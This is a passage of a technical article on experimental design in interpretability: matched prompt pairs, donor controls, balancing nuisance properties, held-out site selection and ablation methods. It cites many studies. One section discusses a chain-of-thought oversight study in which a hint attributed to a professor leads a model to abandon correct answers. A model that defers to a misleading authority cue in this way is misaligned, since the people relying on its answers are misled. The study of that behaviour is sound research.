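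At equal strength, the slot-flipped directions consistently changed the model's behaviour more than the source-independent ones, for all three reasons and for both adding and subtracting the direction. A plausible explanation is that a vector of length 1 at an angle θ to the true abstention direction has a component of only cos θ pushing the model towards abstaining. At 60 degrees, that component has length 0.5, and the rest of the vector points along whatever else separated the two datasets.

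But the test questions came from the slot-flipped set, which gave the slot-flipped directions an advantage. Some pairs are also loosely matched. Replacing lock picking with meal planning removes the harm but also changes the subject. A request for a tutorial on fitting a lock to a front door would have been a closer match.

Slot flipping does not help because of the pairing itself. The mean of the differences is always the difference of the means:

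(1/*n*) Σ (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ) = (1/*n*) Σ *a*ₖ − (1/*n*) Σ *b*ₖ

Here *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the activations on the two prompts of pair *k*. Shuffling the partners would give the same vector. Matching helps because every template appears on both sides, so its contribution largely cancels out of the averages.

An unnoticed difference between prompts can account for most of a steering vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) computed vectors for ten concepts from two sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. With the skewed set, the vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction was 0.849, so the topic direction accounted for about 72% of the vector's squared length (0.849² ≈ 0.72). The steering score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed set.

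Removing the topic component brought the score back to 0.583, which is strong evidence that the topic had caused the drop. This fix requires someone to suspect that the topic is the cause and label it. The paper's own method, which uses concept labels but no topic labels, reached 0.543.

### Matching when no exact partner exists

Images rarely come in pairs that differ in only one property. A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, which can't all be held constant. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, faced this problem when they looked for concept directions in 46 vision models. They did not patch activations, but their method of finding approximate matches would work for patching too.

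They computed the model's embedding of each image, a vector that summarises it, and paired the 2s with the 3s so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible. In symbols, they chose the pairing π that minimises

Σ ‖*e*ₖ − *e*′_π(k)‖

where the *e*ₖ are the embeddings of the 2s and the *e*′ those of the 3s. Picking the closest pair first does not always achieve this. Suppose there are two 2s, A and B, and two 3s, C and D, with these distances:

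| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 6 |

Pairing A with C uses the smallest distance but forces B to pair with D, for a total distance of 7. Pairing A with D and B with C gives a total of 6. An optimal assignment can therefore contain pairs that are not especially close.

The method assumes that images with similar embeddings are also similar in everything except the number. Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether the differences within pairs pointed in a similar direction. They held out one pair, averaged the differences of the others and measured how closely the average aligned with the held-out pair's difference. They repeated this with random pairs as a baseline. The matched pairs aligned more closely than the random pairs in 99.1% of tests across all models and concepts.

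The baseline pairs were unmatched and could contain any number, so the comparison cannot show how much of the agreement comes from the matching procedure. Pairing 2s with other 2s by the same method would give a fairer baseline.

Sonthalia and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they estimated a direction from one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, and checked it on another, such as photographs of raised fingers. The direction beat the baseline in only 52.2% of these tests. For the step from 2 to 3, one model trained on labelled images failed on 8 of 12 such transfers, while a model from the CLIP family, trained on images with captions, passed all 12.

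Matching cannot control for a second property that also differs in every pair. Handwritten 2s and 3s always differ in shape as well as number, so a consistent direction among the digits may reflect shape alone. Only testing whether that direction transfers to fingers, dots or spheres can distinguish number from shape.

### Patching from a different donor

Donor controls measure the effect of whatever else a patch copies along with the feature. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used them in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to study how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. They suspected that the model stores its confidence at the line break right after the answer, before it has to state a rating.

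One study swapped the activation at the line break between questions. A swap between two high-confidence questions, or between two low-confidence ones, introduces foreign content but keeps the level of confidence. A swap between a high-confidence and a low-confidence question also changes the level of confidence. These swaps shifted the stated confidence towards the donor's, beyond the disruption in the same-confidence swaps. The effect peaked at layer 26.

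The control shows that the effect depends on which foreign activation is swapped in. Kumaran and colleagues also conclude that the activation does more than encode content that correlates with confidence, but the swap cannot establish that. If the activation encoded only that a question concerned an obscure person, and later layers converted obscurity into low confidence, donors with low confidence would still lower the rating.

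Donor controls can also overturn a result. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked whether attention heads carry a computation, such as addition, that would still work in another prompt. One head in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model seemed a good candidate for adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring its clean activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from disabling it.

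When Quirke patched an attention head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. Patching from a control prompt that shared the target prompt's computation raised it by 1.338. The patch had moved general context rather than addition, and the source prompt's operation made no visible difference.

Quirke used two further donors. One has the same answer as the target but requires a different computation, which tests whether the patch merely makes an answer more familiar. The other is the target prompt itself, and patching in its own activations should change nothing. Quirke ran the full set of controls on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer in any of them. The method did recover known task representations when the receiving prompt left the task open, so it can detect some kinds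 of transfer, but it may still miss what these heads carry.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a donor prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, so any remaining effect cannot depend on particular tokens. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026) adds donor prompts that have the same answer as the receiving prompt but a different state and rule.

A donor prompt can also leave it unclear why the model's answer changed. Suppose the original prompt states that the red box holds a key and the blue box a coin, and ends with a question about the red box. The donor is identical except that its question is about the blue box. If the patched model answers "coin", the patch may have transferred the donor's answer, or it may have transferred only the question, with the model then retrieving the blue box's contents from its own prompt. If the donor's blue box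 held a ring instead, the model would answer "ring" if the patch transferred the answer and "coin" if it transferred only the question.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tests whether patching transfers the donor's answer or a state that the model combines with the receiving prompt. With ordinary donors, the patched model followed the donor in 316 to 380 of 512 cases per run, which fits both explanations. With donors that introduced a third value, the main models copied the donor's answer in only 12 of 1,994 informative cases. In 1,969, they gave the answer that combines the donor's state with the receiving prompt.

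### A worked case: words with a temporary meaning

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang of the indirect object study) combines several of these controls. It adapts the Stroop test, in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". Under the definition, "forest" is the right answer, but the familiar meaning favours "hospital".

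The matched prompt replaces "doctor" with a neutral word, such as "class", in both the definition and the question, and keeps the same two competing answers. In one example, "forest" led "hospital" by 16.78 in log-probability with the neutral word and by only 8.03 with "doctor". Wang averaged over six neutral words per item because any single one might have its own associations. The familiar meaning reduced the right answer's lead in all 11 models, by 1.31 to 2.71 on average.

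Wang ran the patching experiments on five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using antonyms such as "small means big", where "tiny" is the familiar answer. The two prompts had to be the same length, the key words had to be single tokens, and the familiar meaning had to interfere measurably. These requirements left 32 items for each of four models and 14 for the fifth.

Wang copied activations from the neutral prompt at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the defined word when it reappears in the question. A recovery of 1 means the right answer regained the full lead it had on the neutral prompt. Wang used two controls. The swap control took only the activation at the new meaning from another item, and the different-item control took all three from another item.

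| Model | Layer | All three, same item | Best two positions | Swap control | Different-item control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −4.26 | −4.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 15 | 0.92 | 0.59 | −0.62 | −0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.05 | 0.69 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 3 | 1.04 | 0.68 | −2.43 | −2.27 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1.06 | 0.87 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

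The different-item figures are averages over 50 random reassignments of items, and the highest of the 50 was below zero in every model. In the swap control, recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model.

Wang chose the layer and site that suited the three-position patch, which could have inflated its lead over the two-position patches. To check this, Wang split the items 200 times per model, chose the layer and site on one part and measured the lead on the rest. The average lead was 0.11 to 0.39 depending on the model, and the lead was positive in 83% to 100% of the splits, but the 95% interval included zero in the two instruction-tuned models.

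The strongly negative controls need careful interpretation because an activation from another item brings its own definition. A donor item that defines a word as "cold" inserts "cold" where the prompt says "big". The separate logits fit this explanation. The same-item patch and both controls all lowered the familiar answer's logit, but in every model the controls lowered the right answer's logit by 7.6 to 16.9, far more than the same-item patch did.

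The controls therefore show that recovery depends on content from the right item, but not that the activation links "small" to "big", since it may hold only the word "big". Wang acknowledges this and suggests using a donor with the same target. An item that defines "tiny" as "big" would be one example.

In the three models where Wang patched at layer 2 or 3, the recoveries near 1 are also weaker evidence than they seem. The two prompts differ only in the defined word, which appears in the definition and again in the question. Replacing the activations at both positions before the first layer would be the same as running the neutral prompt, so recovery would be 1 whatever the mechanism. A patch at layer 3 is close to this. When Wang let each combination of positions use its own best layer, patching these two positions alone gave strong recovery near the input.

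The results at layers 12 and 15 are more informative because the same two positions recover only 0.69 and 0.59 there. In any patching study, a strong effect at the changed word in an early layer shows little more than that the model processed the word.

### When the prompts do not line up

Patching requires a rule for which activation in one prompt corresponds to which in the other. Keeping only pairs of equal length solves this, but it excludes many natural examples. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studies choices between rewards at different times, and the amounts and delays take up different numbers of tokens. The prompts share section markers, so the study aligns the markers and spaces the positions between them proportionally. If a section runs from *a* to *b* in one prompt and from *a*′ to *b*′ in the other, position *p* corresponds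 to

*p*′ = *a*′ + (*p* − *a*)(*b*′ − *a*′) / (*b* − *a*)

If a section runs from token 10 to 14 in one prompt and from 10 to 18 in the other, matching positions proportionally maps token 12 to token 14. Both tokens are halfway through the section, but they may not play the same role. For example, the middle of "ten years" has no real counterpart in "six and a half months".

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) avoids the problem by patching positions in the model's response, which line up even when the prompts have different lengths. Patching two groups of influential tokens together recovered 16.2% of the difference between prompts in one model and 19.3% in another. Across the study's patches, recovery was about 2.3 to 8.1 times that from patching the same number of random tokens. However, this method cannot locate anything in the prompt itself.

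Some properties cannot change alone, even in closely matched prompts. Mueller and colleagues study carrying in addition by pairing 27 + 64 with 21 + 60. The last digits add up to 11 in the first sum, so the model has to carry a 1, but they add up to only 1 in the second sum, so there is nothing to carry. The answers, 91 and 81, end in the same digit but differ by the carried ten.

Both last digits in the question had to change to keep the answer's last digit the same. A component that only detects the digit 7 would respond to this pair in the same way as one that computes the carry. Telling them apart requires additional pairs, in which the digits change but the carry does not.

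## Balanced samples, control cases and held-out tests

Patching studies usually average over dozens or hundreds of prompt pairs. Small unwanted differences between prompts may cancel out in the average, but differences that consistently accompany the feature add their own effect to it. Increasing the sample size makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

### Balancing a nuisance property

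A sample is balanced if each nuisance property occurs equally often with and without the feature under study. The hypothetical network from earlier favours "Paris" after any tower. An experimenter patches in activations from many donor prompts and compares the results for prompts about Paris landmarks with those for prompts about landmarks elsewhere. Being in Paris has an effect of 0, and for simplicity we set the effect of being a tower to 1.

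Suppose 80% of the Paris landmarks in the sample are towers, but only 20% of the others. The average effect is then 0.8 for the Paris donors and 0.2 for the rest, so being in Paris appears to have an effect of

0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

If half the landmarks in each group are towers, the apparent effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. More generally, let *F* be the true effect of the feature and *N* that of the nuisance property, which occurs in a share *p*₁ of the items with the feature and a share *p*₀ of the items without it. Then

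apparent effect = *F* + *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Balancing makes the bracket zero, so the experimenter does not need to know *N*.

With 100 donors in each group, one way to balance the sample is to discard donors until 20 of each kind remain: Paris towers, other Paris landmarks, towers elsewhere and other landmarks elsewhere. This keeps only 80 of the 200 donors. Another way is to compare Paris towers with towers elsewhere, compare other Paris landmarks with other landmarks elsewhere, and average the two differences. The average is also 0, and this method uses every donor.

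The formula assumes that being a tower has the same effect in Paris as elsewhere. If the effect differs, the result depends on the share of towers even in a balanced sample.

Patches at some sites change a model's output much more often than patches at others, so a model trained to predict whether a patch will change the output can do well by guessing from the site alone. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to make this prediction, so they balanced the changed and unchanged outcomes by layer and type of token.

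### Blank spaces mistaken for specialised layers

To find out which layers matter for a task, researchers often disturb the early or late layers of a model and compare the damage on two kinds of text. If disturbing the early layers does more extra damage to maths than disturbing the late ones, the early layers seem to specialise in maths. The usual measure is

interaction = (early damage on maths − early damage on prose) − (late damage on maths − late damage on prose)

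where damage is the drop in accuracy.

Another team examined this measure in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), using Wikipedia text and worked solutions to school maths problems. They moved the output of each layer in the first or last third of the model 20% of the way towards its average for that kind of text. They then compared the model's top prediction with the token three places beyond the text it had read. The interaction was positive in all five models, which looked like evidence of early specialisation.

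However, the two kinds of text require the model to predict different tokens. In "The answer is 9", the space before the number is a separate token, so the model sometimes has to predict a blank space. For the Qwen model, spaces made up 8.1% of the tokens to predict in the maths solutions and 2.5% in the Wikipedia text. The team split the interaction by type of token in three models:

| Model | All tokens | Spaces only | Without spaces | Wikipedia's mix of tokens |
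|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | +0.52 | −0.025 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.043 | +0.82 | −0.033 | −0.012 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.042 | +0.72 | −0.013 | +0.007 |

The effect comes entirely from spaces. With the late layers disturbed, the models predicted a space at 70% to 91% of all positions in the maths text, whatever the right token was, so their accuracy on spaces rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. This gain enters the formula as negative late damage, which makes the interaction positive. The apparent early specialisation was therefore a corruption artefact from the late layers. On Wikipedia text, the disturbed models mostly defaulted to a comma or "and".

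Balancing alone would not have been enough, because the interaction depends on which mix of tokens both texts are given. For Qwen, it is +0.021 with the maths solutions' mix, +0.004 with the combined mix of the two texts, and −0.012 with Wikipedia's mix. Even the sign changes, because the effect on spaces is so different from the effect on other tokens. In the Llama and Gemma models, giving both texts the maths mix slightly increases the interaction. The unequal proportions therefore explain only part of the result, and the separate figures for each type of token are more informative than any balanced average.

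Li and colleagues also equalised the size of the disturbance, because it might have been stronger on one kind of text. The interaction over all tokens stayed positive, at +0.027, +0.040 and +0.040 in the three models, which rules out unequal strength as the cause. In another control, they shuffled the reasoning in the maths solutions while keeping the same tokens. None of the three models showed a positive effect on content words, but this adds little because content words had shown no positive effect in the original order either. It would be more useful to know whether the effect over all tokens survives the shuffling.

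The original finding had replicated across models, but the same mix of tokens had produced it each time. The same problem appeared with other pairs of texts. Before running any model on new pairs, the team used tokenizer statistics to rate each pair's risk of giving a misleading result. All 14 positive interactions among the medium- and high-risk pairs became negative without spaces, compared with only 2 of the 10 among the remaining pairs.

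### Swapping the answer letters

In multiple-choice questions, the letter of the right answer is a nuisance property. A mirrored pair, which is the same question with its two options in both orders, controls for it. Suppose a patch adds 1 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one because of the answers' content, and also adds 2 to the lead of "A" over "B" regardless of content. The measured effect is 1 + 2 = 3 when the right answer is A and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is B. Averaging the two measurements gives the content effect, 1, and halving their difference gives the letter effect, 2.

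Counterbalancing applies the same idea to a whole sample by making each letter correct equally often. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) averages the activations and the model's choice probabilities over the two orders. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) has a model judge answers with the labels X and Y, because A to D already label the answers, and counterbalances the meanings of X and Y. It also adjusts statistically for each answer's letter, length and probability under the model. This adjustment can use every item, but it removes only the kind of relationship the statistical model assumes.

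In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that a change of letters could erase an apparently strong steering effect. They used descriptions of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. They computed steering vectors from prompts that listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed only the way the model had to answer:

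| Answer format | What the model had to give | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A for taboo, B for normal, C for expected | 4.94 |
| Reversed | A for expected, B for normal, C for taboo | 0.00 |
| Direct | The word itself, such as "expected" | 5.49 |
| Opaque | A made-up codeword, such as "wug" for "expected" | 4.71 |

The effects are averages over four models and three pairs of labels. Each is the shift towards the intended label minus the shift from random vectors of equal length, with this difference divided by its standard deviation across items.

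In the reversed condition, the vectors still pushed the models towards the letters that had been right in the original format, even though the result was zero. A plausible explanation is that the vectors pushed towards both the meaning and the letter, and that reversing the letters made the two effects cancel.

Part of the vectors' strong effect on direct answers may come from making a particular word more likely, rather than from the label's meaning. Gao and colleagues also built a vector from prompts that merely named a label, with no social situation. It had nearly the same effect on direct answers, 2.6 against 2.8 on the unstandardised scale, and little effect in the other formats. The codeword result is better evidence that the vectors carry meaning, because the codewords never appeared in the prompts that produced them.

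Gao and colleagues tested all six ways of assigning three letters to three labels. On the unstandardised scale, the shift towards the intended label ranged from −0.97 to 4.63, which was the value for the original assignment, and averaged about 1.0. Each label is paired with each letter equally often across the six assignments, so a constant preference for any letter cancels out in the average. By this estimate, less than a quarter of the original effect was independent of the letters.

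The original format also tied each letter to a row of the list. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues varied the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. In all four models, the vectors favoured the original letter, or its counterpart in the new set, over the original row. In one model, Qwen, they favoured the meaning over both. In another dataset, about whether actions are bad, OK or good, the vectors also favoured the meaning over the letter on average across the models. The influence of the letters therefore has to be tested separately for each model and task.

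Counterbalancing can also improve the vector itself. Gao and colleagues computed vectors under all six assignments, averaged them and rescaled the result to the original length. This raised the effect on direct answers from 2.85 to 3.91 but lowered the effect in the original format from 4.62 to 1.26, so testing only in the original format would have favoured the worse vector.

A remapped format is a fair test only if the model can match each symbol to its assigned meaning. Before steering, Gao and colleagues asked each model questions such as "Which identifier means taboo?" and kept the 62 of 72 combinations of model, assignment and symbols that passed. Without this check, a steering effect could disappear because the model had matched the symbols to the wrong meanings.

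### Items whose answer did not change

A control case is an item that received the same treatment as the others but showed no change in behaviour. Suppose a misleading hint changes a model's answer to some questions but not to others. Patching in activations from a run without the hint should undo the change. If the same patch has just as strong an effect on questions where the answer never changed, it probably does something more general than remove the hint's influence.

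*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this control to a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. A hint attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the professor's answer with it.

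The team wanted to find a small set of activations responsible for the switch. They treated the hinted run as the corrupted run, patched in activations from the run without the hint, and measured restoration. Restoration is the normalised effect on the logit difference between the right answer and the hinted one, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

They then searched 144 sites, covering six layers and the last 24 token positions, in 33 changed cases and 33 matched controls. They found sites with greater restoration in the changed cases than in the controls. But when they patched the selected sites together, restoration was lower in the changed cases than in the controls. The same happened in a held-out test, where they chose sites using some of the changed cases and tested them on others. The search was the only one of seven tests to favour the changed cases.

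The held-out test failed to establish greater restoration in the changed cases, but it does not show that the hint has no specific mechanism. One reason is that the denominator, clean − hinted, can be much smaller in control cases. Consider two invented examples:

| | Clean | Hinted | Patched | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed case | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 / 4 = 0.50 |
| Control case | 3 | 2.8 | 2.95 | 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75 |

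The patch moved the logit difference by 2 in the changed case and by 0.15 in the control, but restoration was higher in the control.

Clipping the values can make this worse. Suppose a patch has no systematic effect on the control case and moves its logit difference up or down by 0.2 at random. Restoration would be 1 or −1 with equal probability, so it would average 0. Clipping changes the −1 values to 0, which raises the average to 0.5. Li and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn against reading the negative results as evidence of a weaker mechanism. Reporting the raw change in the logit difference as well would make the two groups easier to compare.

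Selecting cases can also make the groups unequal. For a related analysis, the team kept cases with a restoration of at least 0.5. Changed cases also had to outperform patches at random layers and in random directions. This requirement did not apply to controls, so the 11 changed cases and 21 controls that remained had passed different tests.

The hint may influence even well-matched controls. If it lowers the right answer's lead from 3 to 0.5, the model still answers correctly, and the question counts as a control. The same mechanism may then operate in both groups, and a patch that removes it would affect both. It may therefore be better to compare the patch's effect with the size of the hint's effect on each question than to divide the questions into changed and unchanged.

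### Choosing a site and testing it

An experimenter who tries 144 sites and reports the best one will usually find something, even if none of them matters. Suppose restoration has a standard deviation of 0.3 across cases. The difference between the averages of two groups of 33 then has a standard error of

0.3 × √(2/33) ≈ 0.074

If no site had any effect and the sites were independent, the best of the 144 would show a difference of about 2.6 standard errors, or 0.19. Neighbouring sites in a real model give similar results, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but not zero. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level does not solve the problem, because the chance of at least one false positive among 144 independent sites is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or over 99.9%.

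The remedy is to choose the site on one part of the data and measure its effect on another. The same applies to the layer, the strength of the intervention and any other setting the experimenter chooses based on its results. With few items, the experimenter can swap the two parts and repeat the process, or repeat the split many times, as Wang did in the study of words with temporary meanings.

The separation between selection and test data is easy to break. In one of its seven tests, the chain-of-thought study chose candidate layers on separate cases, but then picked the best layer and position within each test case. The second choice uses the test data, so it can inflate restoration in both groups. It can also distort the comparison between them if the results are noisier in one group.

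When some items are near copies of one another, a random split can put copies in both the training data and the test data. Gao and colleagues kept all items with the same setting and behaviour together, so that cooking on a boat, for example, could not appear in both. They also treated these groups as the unit when calculating uncertainty, which widened the intervals by 9% to 30% compared with treating every pair as independent.

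A held-out test gives a fair estimate for the chosen setting, but that setting may be far from typical. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses separate calibration data to choose a task, layer and steering strength that produce a strong effect. As the paper notes, its experiment can therefore show how steering works when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds.

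### Where balancing falls short

Experimenters can deliberately balance only the properties they know about. For example, in one version of the experiment on maths and Wikipedia text, the team scored predictions of the next token and blended in activations from other passages. This time they found a positive interaction for content words alone in all five models, between +0.009 and +0.015. Spaces could not have caused it, because the comparison excluded them.

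The cause was mostly a second imbalance, in how easy the content words were to predict. Without any disturbance, Qwen2.5-7B predicted 88% of them in the maths solutions and 39% in the Wikipedia text. The disturbance removed most correct predictions, so accuracy could fall further on the maths solutions. For example, disturbing the early layers might remove 93% of correct predictions in both kinds of text, and disturbing the late layers 90%. The gap between early and late damage would then be 0.03 × 0.88 ≈ 0.026 on maths and 0.03 × 0.39 ≈ 0.012 on Wikipedia text. This gives an interaction of about 0.015, even though the layers play the same role in both.

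The conclusion depends on which property the experimenter balances. After the team balanced the share of words that the model already predicted, the interaction ranged from −0.003 to +0.003, and all five intervals included zero. But when they balanced properties of the text instead, such as whether a word had already occurred, a smaller positive effect remained, clearly above zero in four of the five models.

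Filling the slots of a template at random offers some protection against properties the experimenter has not identified. If names are drawn at random, for instance, their length and frequency will balance on average. Randomization does not help with properties tied to the feature itself, such as the shape of a handwritten digit.

A balanced sample can also become unbalanced when the experimenter drops items. Many patching studies keep only the questions that the model answers correctly, because a clean run with the wrong answer gives the patch nothing to restore. Suppose a model answers correctly if it knows the fact or if the question contains an obvious clue. Each is true of half the questions, independently of the other:

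| | Clue | No clue |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact | 25 correct | 25 correct |
| Does not know it | 25 correct | 25 wrong |

In the full set, clues are equally common for known and unknown facts. Among the 75 correct answers, half of the known facts and all of the unknown ones come with a clue. If a clue raises the measurement by 1 and knowledge has no effect, knowledge appears to have an effect of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in this subset.

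Filtering does not always change the result. Gao and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 309 of 1,536 pairs that a model had answered correctly under all six letter assignments. The preference for the original letters over the meaning was 0.43, almost the same as the 0.45 they found on the 666 pairs answered correctly in the original format. This comparison is easy to run, but it gives little information about the items that the model gets wrong under every format.

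Each additional property also divides the sample further. Five yes-or-no properties and one feature give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 items has fewer than 16 per combination on average. Halving the number of items in a group makes its standard error about 1.4 times as large.

Some combinations hardly occur. In the study of token types, one comparison of maths solutions with children's stories had only four pairs of passages in which both contained a number to predict, and the team did not estimate effects from fewer than ten pairs. Estimates from groups just above that limit can also be imprecise. For Qwen, a comparison of two low-risk texts rested on 13 pairs with spaces, and its interval ran from −0.13 to +0.23, nearly six times as wide as in the comparison with children's stories. The team had predicted that intervals for low-risk texts would include zero, but an interval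 that wide could easily include zero even if there were a real effect.

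## What to put in place of a removed activation

To test whether a model depends on a component, researchers often ablate it by replacing its activation with an uninformative value. They have to supply some value because the later layers always take a vector as input. Every value, including zero, has its own effect on those layers, and that effect becomes part of the component's measured importance.

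### Five kinds of replacement

Let *A*(*x*) be a component's activation on prompt *x*, and let *M*(*x*, *a*) be the model's output when the experimenter sets that activation to *a*. Let *X*′ be a random prompt from the same task, chosen independently of *x*, and let E denote an average over prompts.

| Ablation | Replacement for *A*(*x*) | What it leaves in or puts in |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Leaves nothing of the component's output |
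| Mean | E[*A*(*X*′)] | Leaves what the task's prompts have in common |
| Resample | *A*(*X*′) | Leaves what they have in common, puts in details of another prompt |
| Counterfactual | *A*(π(*x*)), where π(*x*) is a prompt matched to *x* | Leaves what *x* shares with its partner, puts in the partner's details |
| Optimal | The constant *a*\* that minimises E[loss(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*))] | Puts in whatever fixed value disturbs the output least |

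The loss in the last row measures how far the ablated model's output is from the normal output *M*(*X*). Counterfactual ablation is the same as patching from a matched donor prompt. A variant, the counterfactual mean, averages over many such prompts.

*Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average over prompts and an input-dependent deviation. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose a head raises every name's logit by 2 and the correct name's by 1 more. Averaging over many prompts keeps the general boost for names but spreads the extra point thinly across all the names that were correct in any prompt. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use this difference between the ablations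 to shrink models. Zero ablation is equivalent to deleting a component, and mean ablation to replacing it with a fixed bias.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. Deletion removes information that the model would have used, while spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information. A spoofed model may treat the prompt as a different one, or receive conflicting signals and behave as it never did in training. The dormant pathway in the earlier landmark example, which needs signals from two different landmarks at once, is a case of conflicting signals.

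A toy model shows the difference. Half of its prompts are about the Eiffel Tower and half are about the Colosseum. Its answer, Paris or Rome, depends on a single activation, which is 4 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum. The later layers give Paris a probability of 1% when the activation is 0, 50% when it is 1, and 99% when it is 2 or more.

The loss gap is the average KL divergence between the normal output and the ablated one. If the ablated model confidently names the wrong city, the divergence is

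0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.50

If it gives each city 50%, the divergence is about 0.64.

| Ablation | Value | Result | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Always Rome | 2.25 |
| Mean | 2 | Always Paris | 2.25 |
| Resample | 0 or 4 at random | Wrong half the time | 2.25 |
| Counterfactual, with the other landmark | 0 for the Eiffel Tower, 4 for the Colosseum | Always wrong | 4.50 |
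| Optimal | 1 | 50% for each city | 0.64 |

Without the activation, a sensible model would have no basis for favouring either city, so deletion accounts for 0.64 of the zero, mean and resample gaps. The other 1.61 comes from spoofing. Counterfactual ablation does even worse because the partner always points to the wrong city. A more neutral partner, such as a prompt about an invented landmark, might have avoided this.

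The mean is 2, a value the activation never takes on a real prompt. But 0 and 4, which both occur in normal runs, can spoof too, so Li and Janson do not equate spoofing with being off-distribution. Changing almost any component of a network produces a combination that would never occur naturally, because the components depend so closely on one another. This does no harm if the later layers respond to the new value as they did to the old one.

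### Why the best constant gives the smallest gap

Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can have a smaller loss gap than the optimal constant. Let *g*(*a*) be the average loss when the experimenter uses the constant *a* on every prompt:

*g*(*a*) = E[loss(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*))]

The proof has three steps:

1. Take any method that draws its replacement *R* without looking at the prompt. Zero and mean ablation always draw the same value, while resampling draws a different one each time.
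2. Knowing that *R* = *a* reveals nothing about the prompt, so the average loss in those cases is *g*(*a*). The method's overall loss gap is therefore E[*g*(*R*)].
3. By definition, *g*(*a*\*) is the smallest value that *g* can take. An average of values of *g* cannot be smaller than that, so E[*g*(*R*)] ≥ *g*(*a*\*).

The second step fails for counterfactual ablation. In the toy model, a counterfactual replacement of 4 occurs only on Colosseum prompts, where the loss is 4.50. If every prompt received a 4 instead, the average loss would be *g*(4) = 2.25. A replacement that depends on the input can also reduce the gap. In the extreme case, replacing each activation with itself gives a gap of 0.

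All the independent methods remove everything the activation held about the particular prompt. Li and Janson conclude that any gap beyond the optimal one is due entirely to spoofing. But the optimal gap may itself include some spoofing. If the toy model's later layers jumped from 1% to 99% with nothing in between, every constant, including the optimal one, would have a gap of 2.25. Li and Janson acknowledge this limit for components that normally carry strong, exact information.

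The theorem also assumes that the experimenter has found the best constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which may stop short of the true minimum. If the output depends linearly on the activation, with a slope unrelated to the activation's value, and the loss is squared error, the mean is already optimal. For other cases, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a study of network pruning, derives an approximation for a single unit:

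*c*\* = (Σ *h*ₛ*a*ₛ − Σ *g*ₛ) / Σ *h*ₛ

Here *a*ₛ is the unit's activation on example *s*, *g*ₛ is the slope of the loss there and *h*ₛ is its curvature. Examples with higher curvature get more weight in the average, and the slopes shift the result towards lower loss. If the curvature is the same for every example and the slopes sum to zero, the formula gives the ordinary mean. It relies on a quadratic approximation of the loss, so it can miss a better value that is far from the original activations.

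### Six ablations on the indirect object task

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small by ablating each attention head and MLP separately on the indirect object task. The counterfactual prompts replaced the names with random, distinct ones, which removed the repetition that identifies the right answer.

| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Average gap |
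|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
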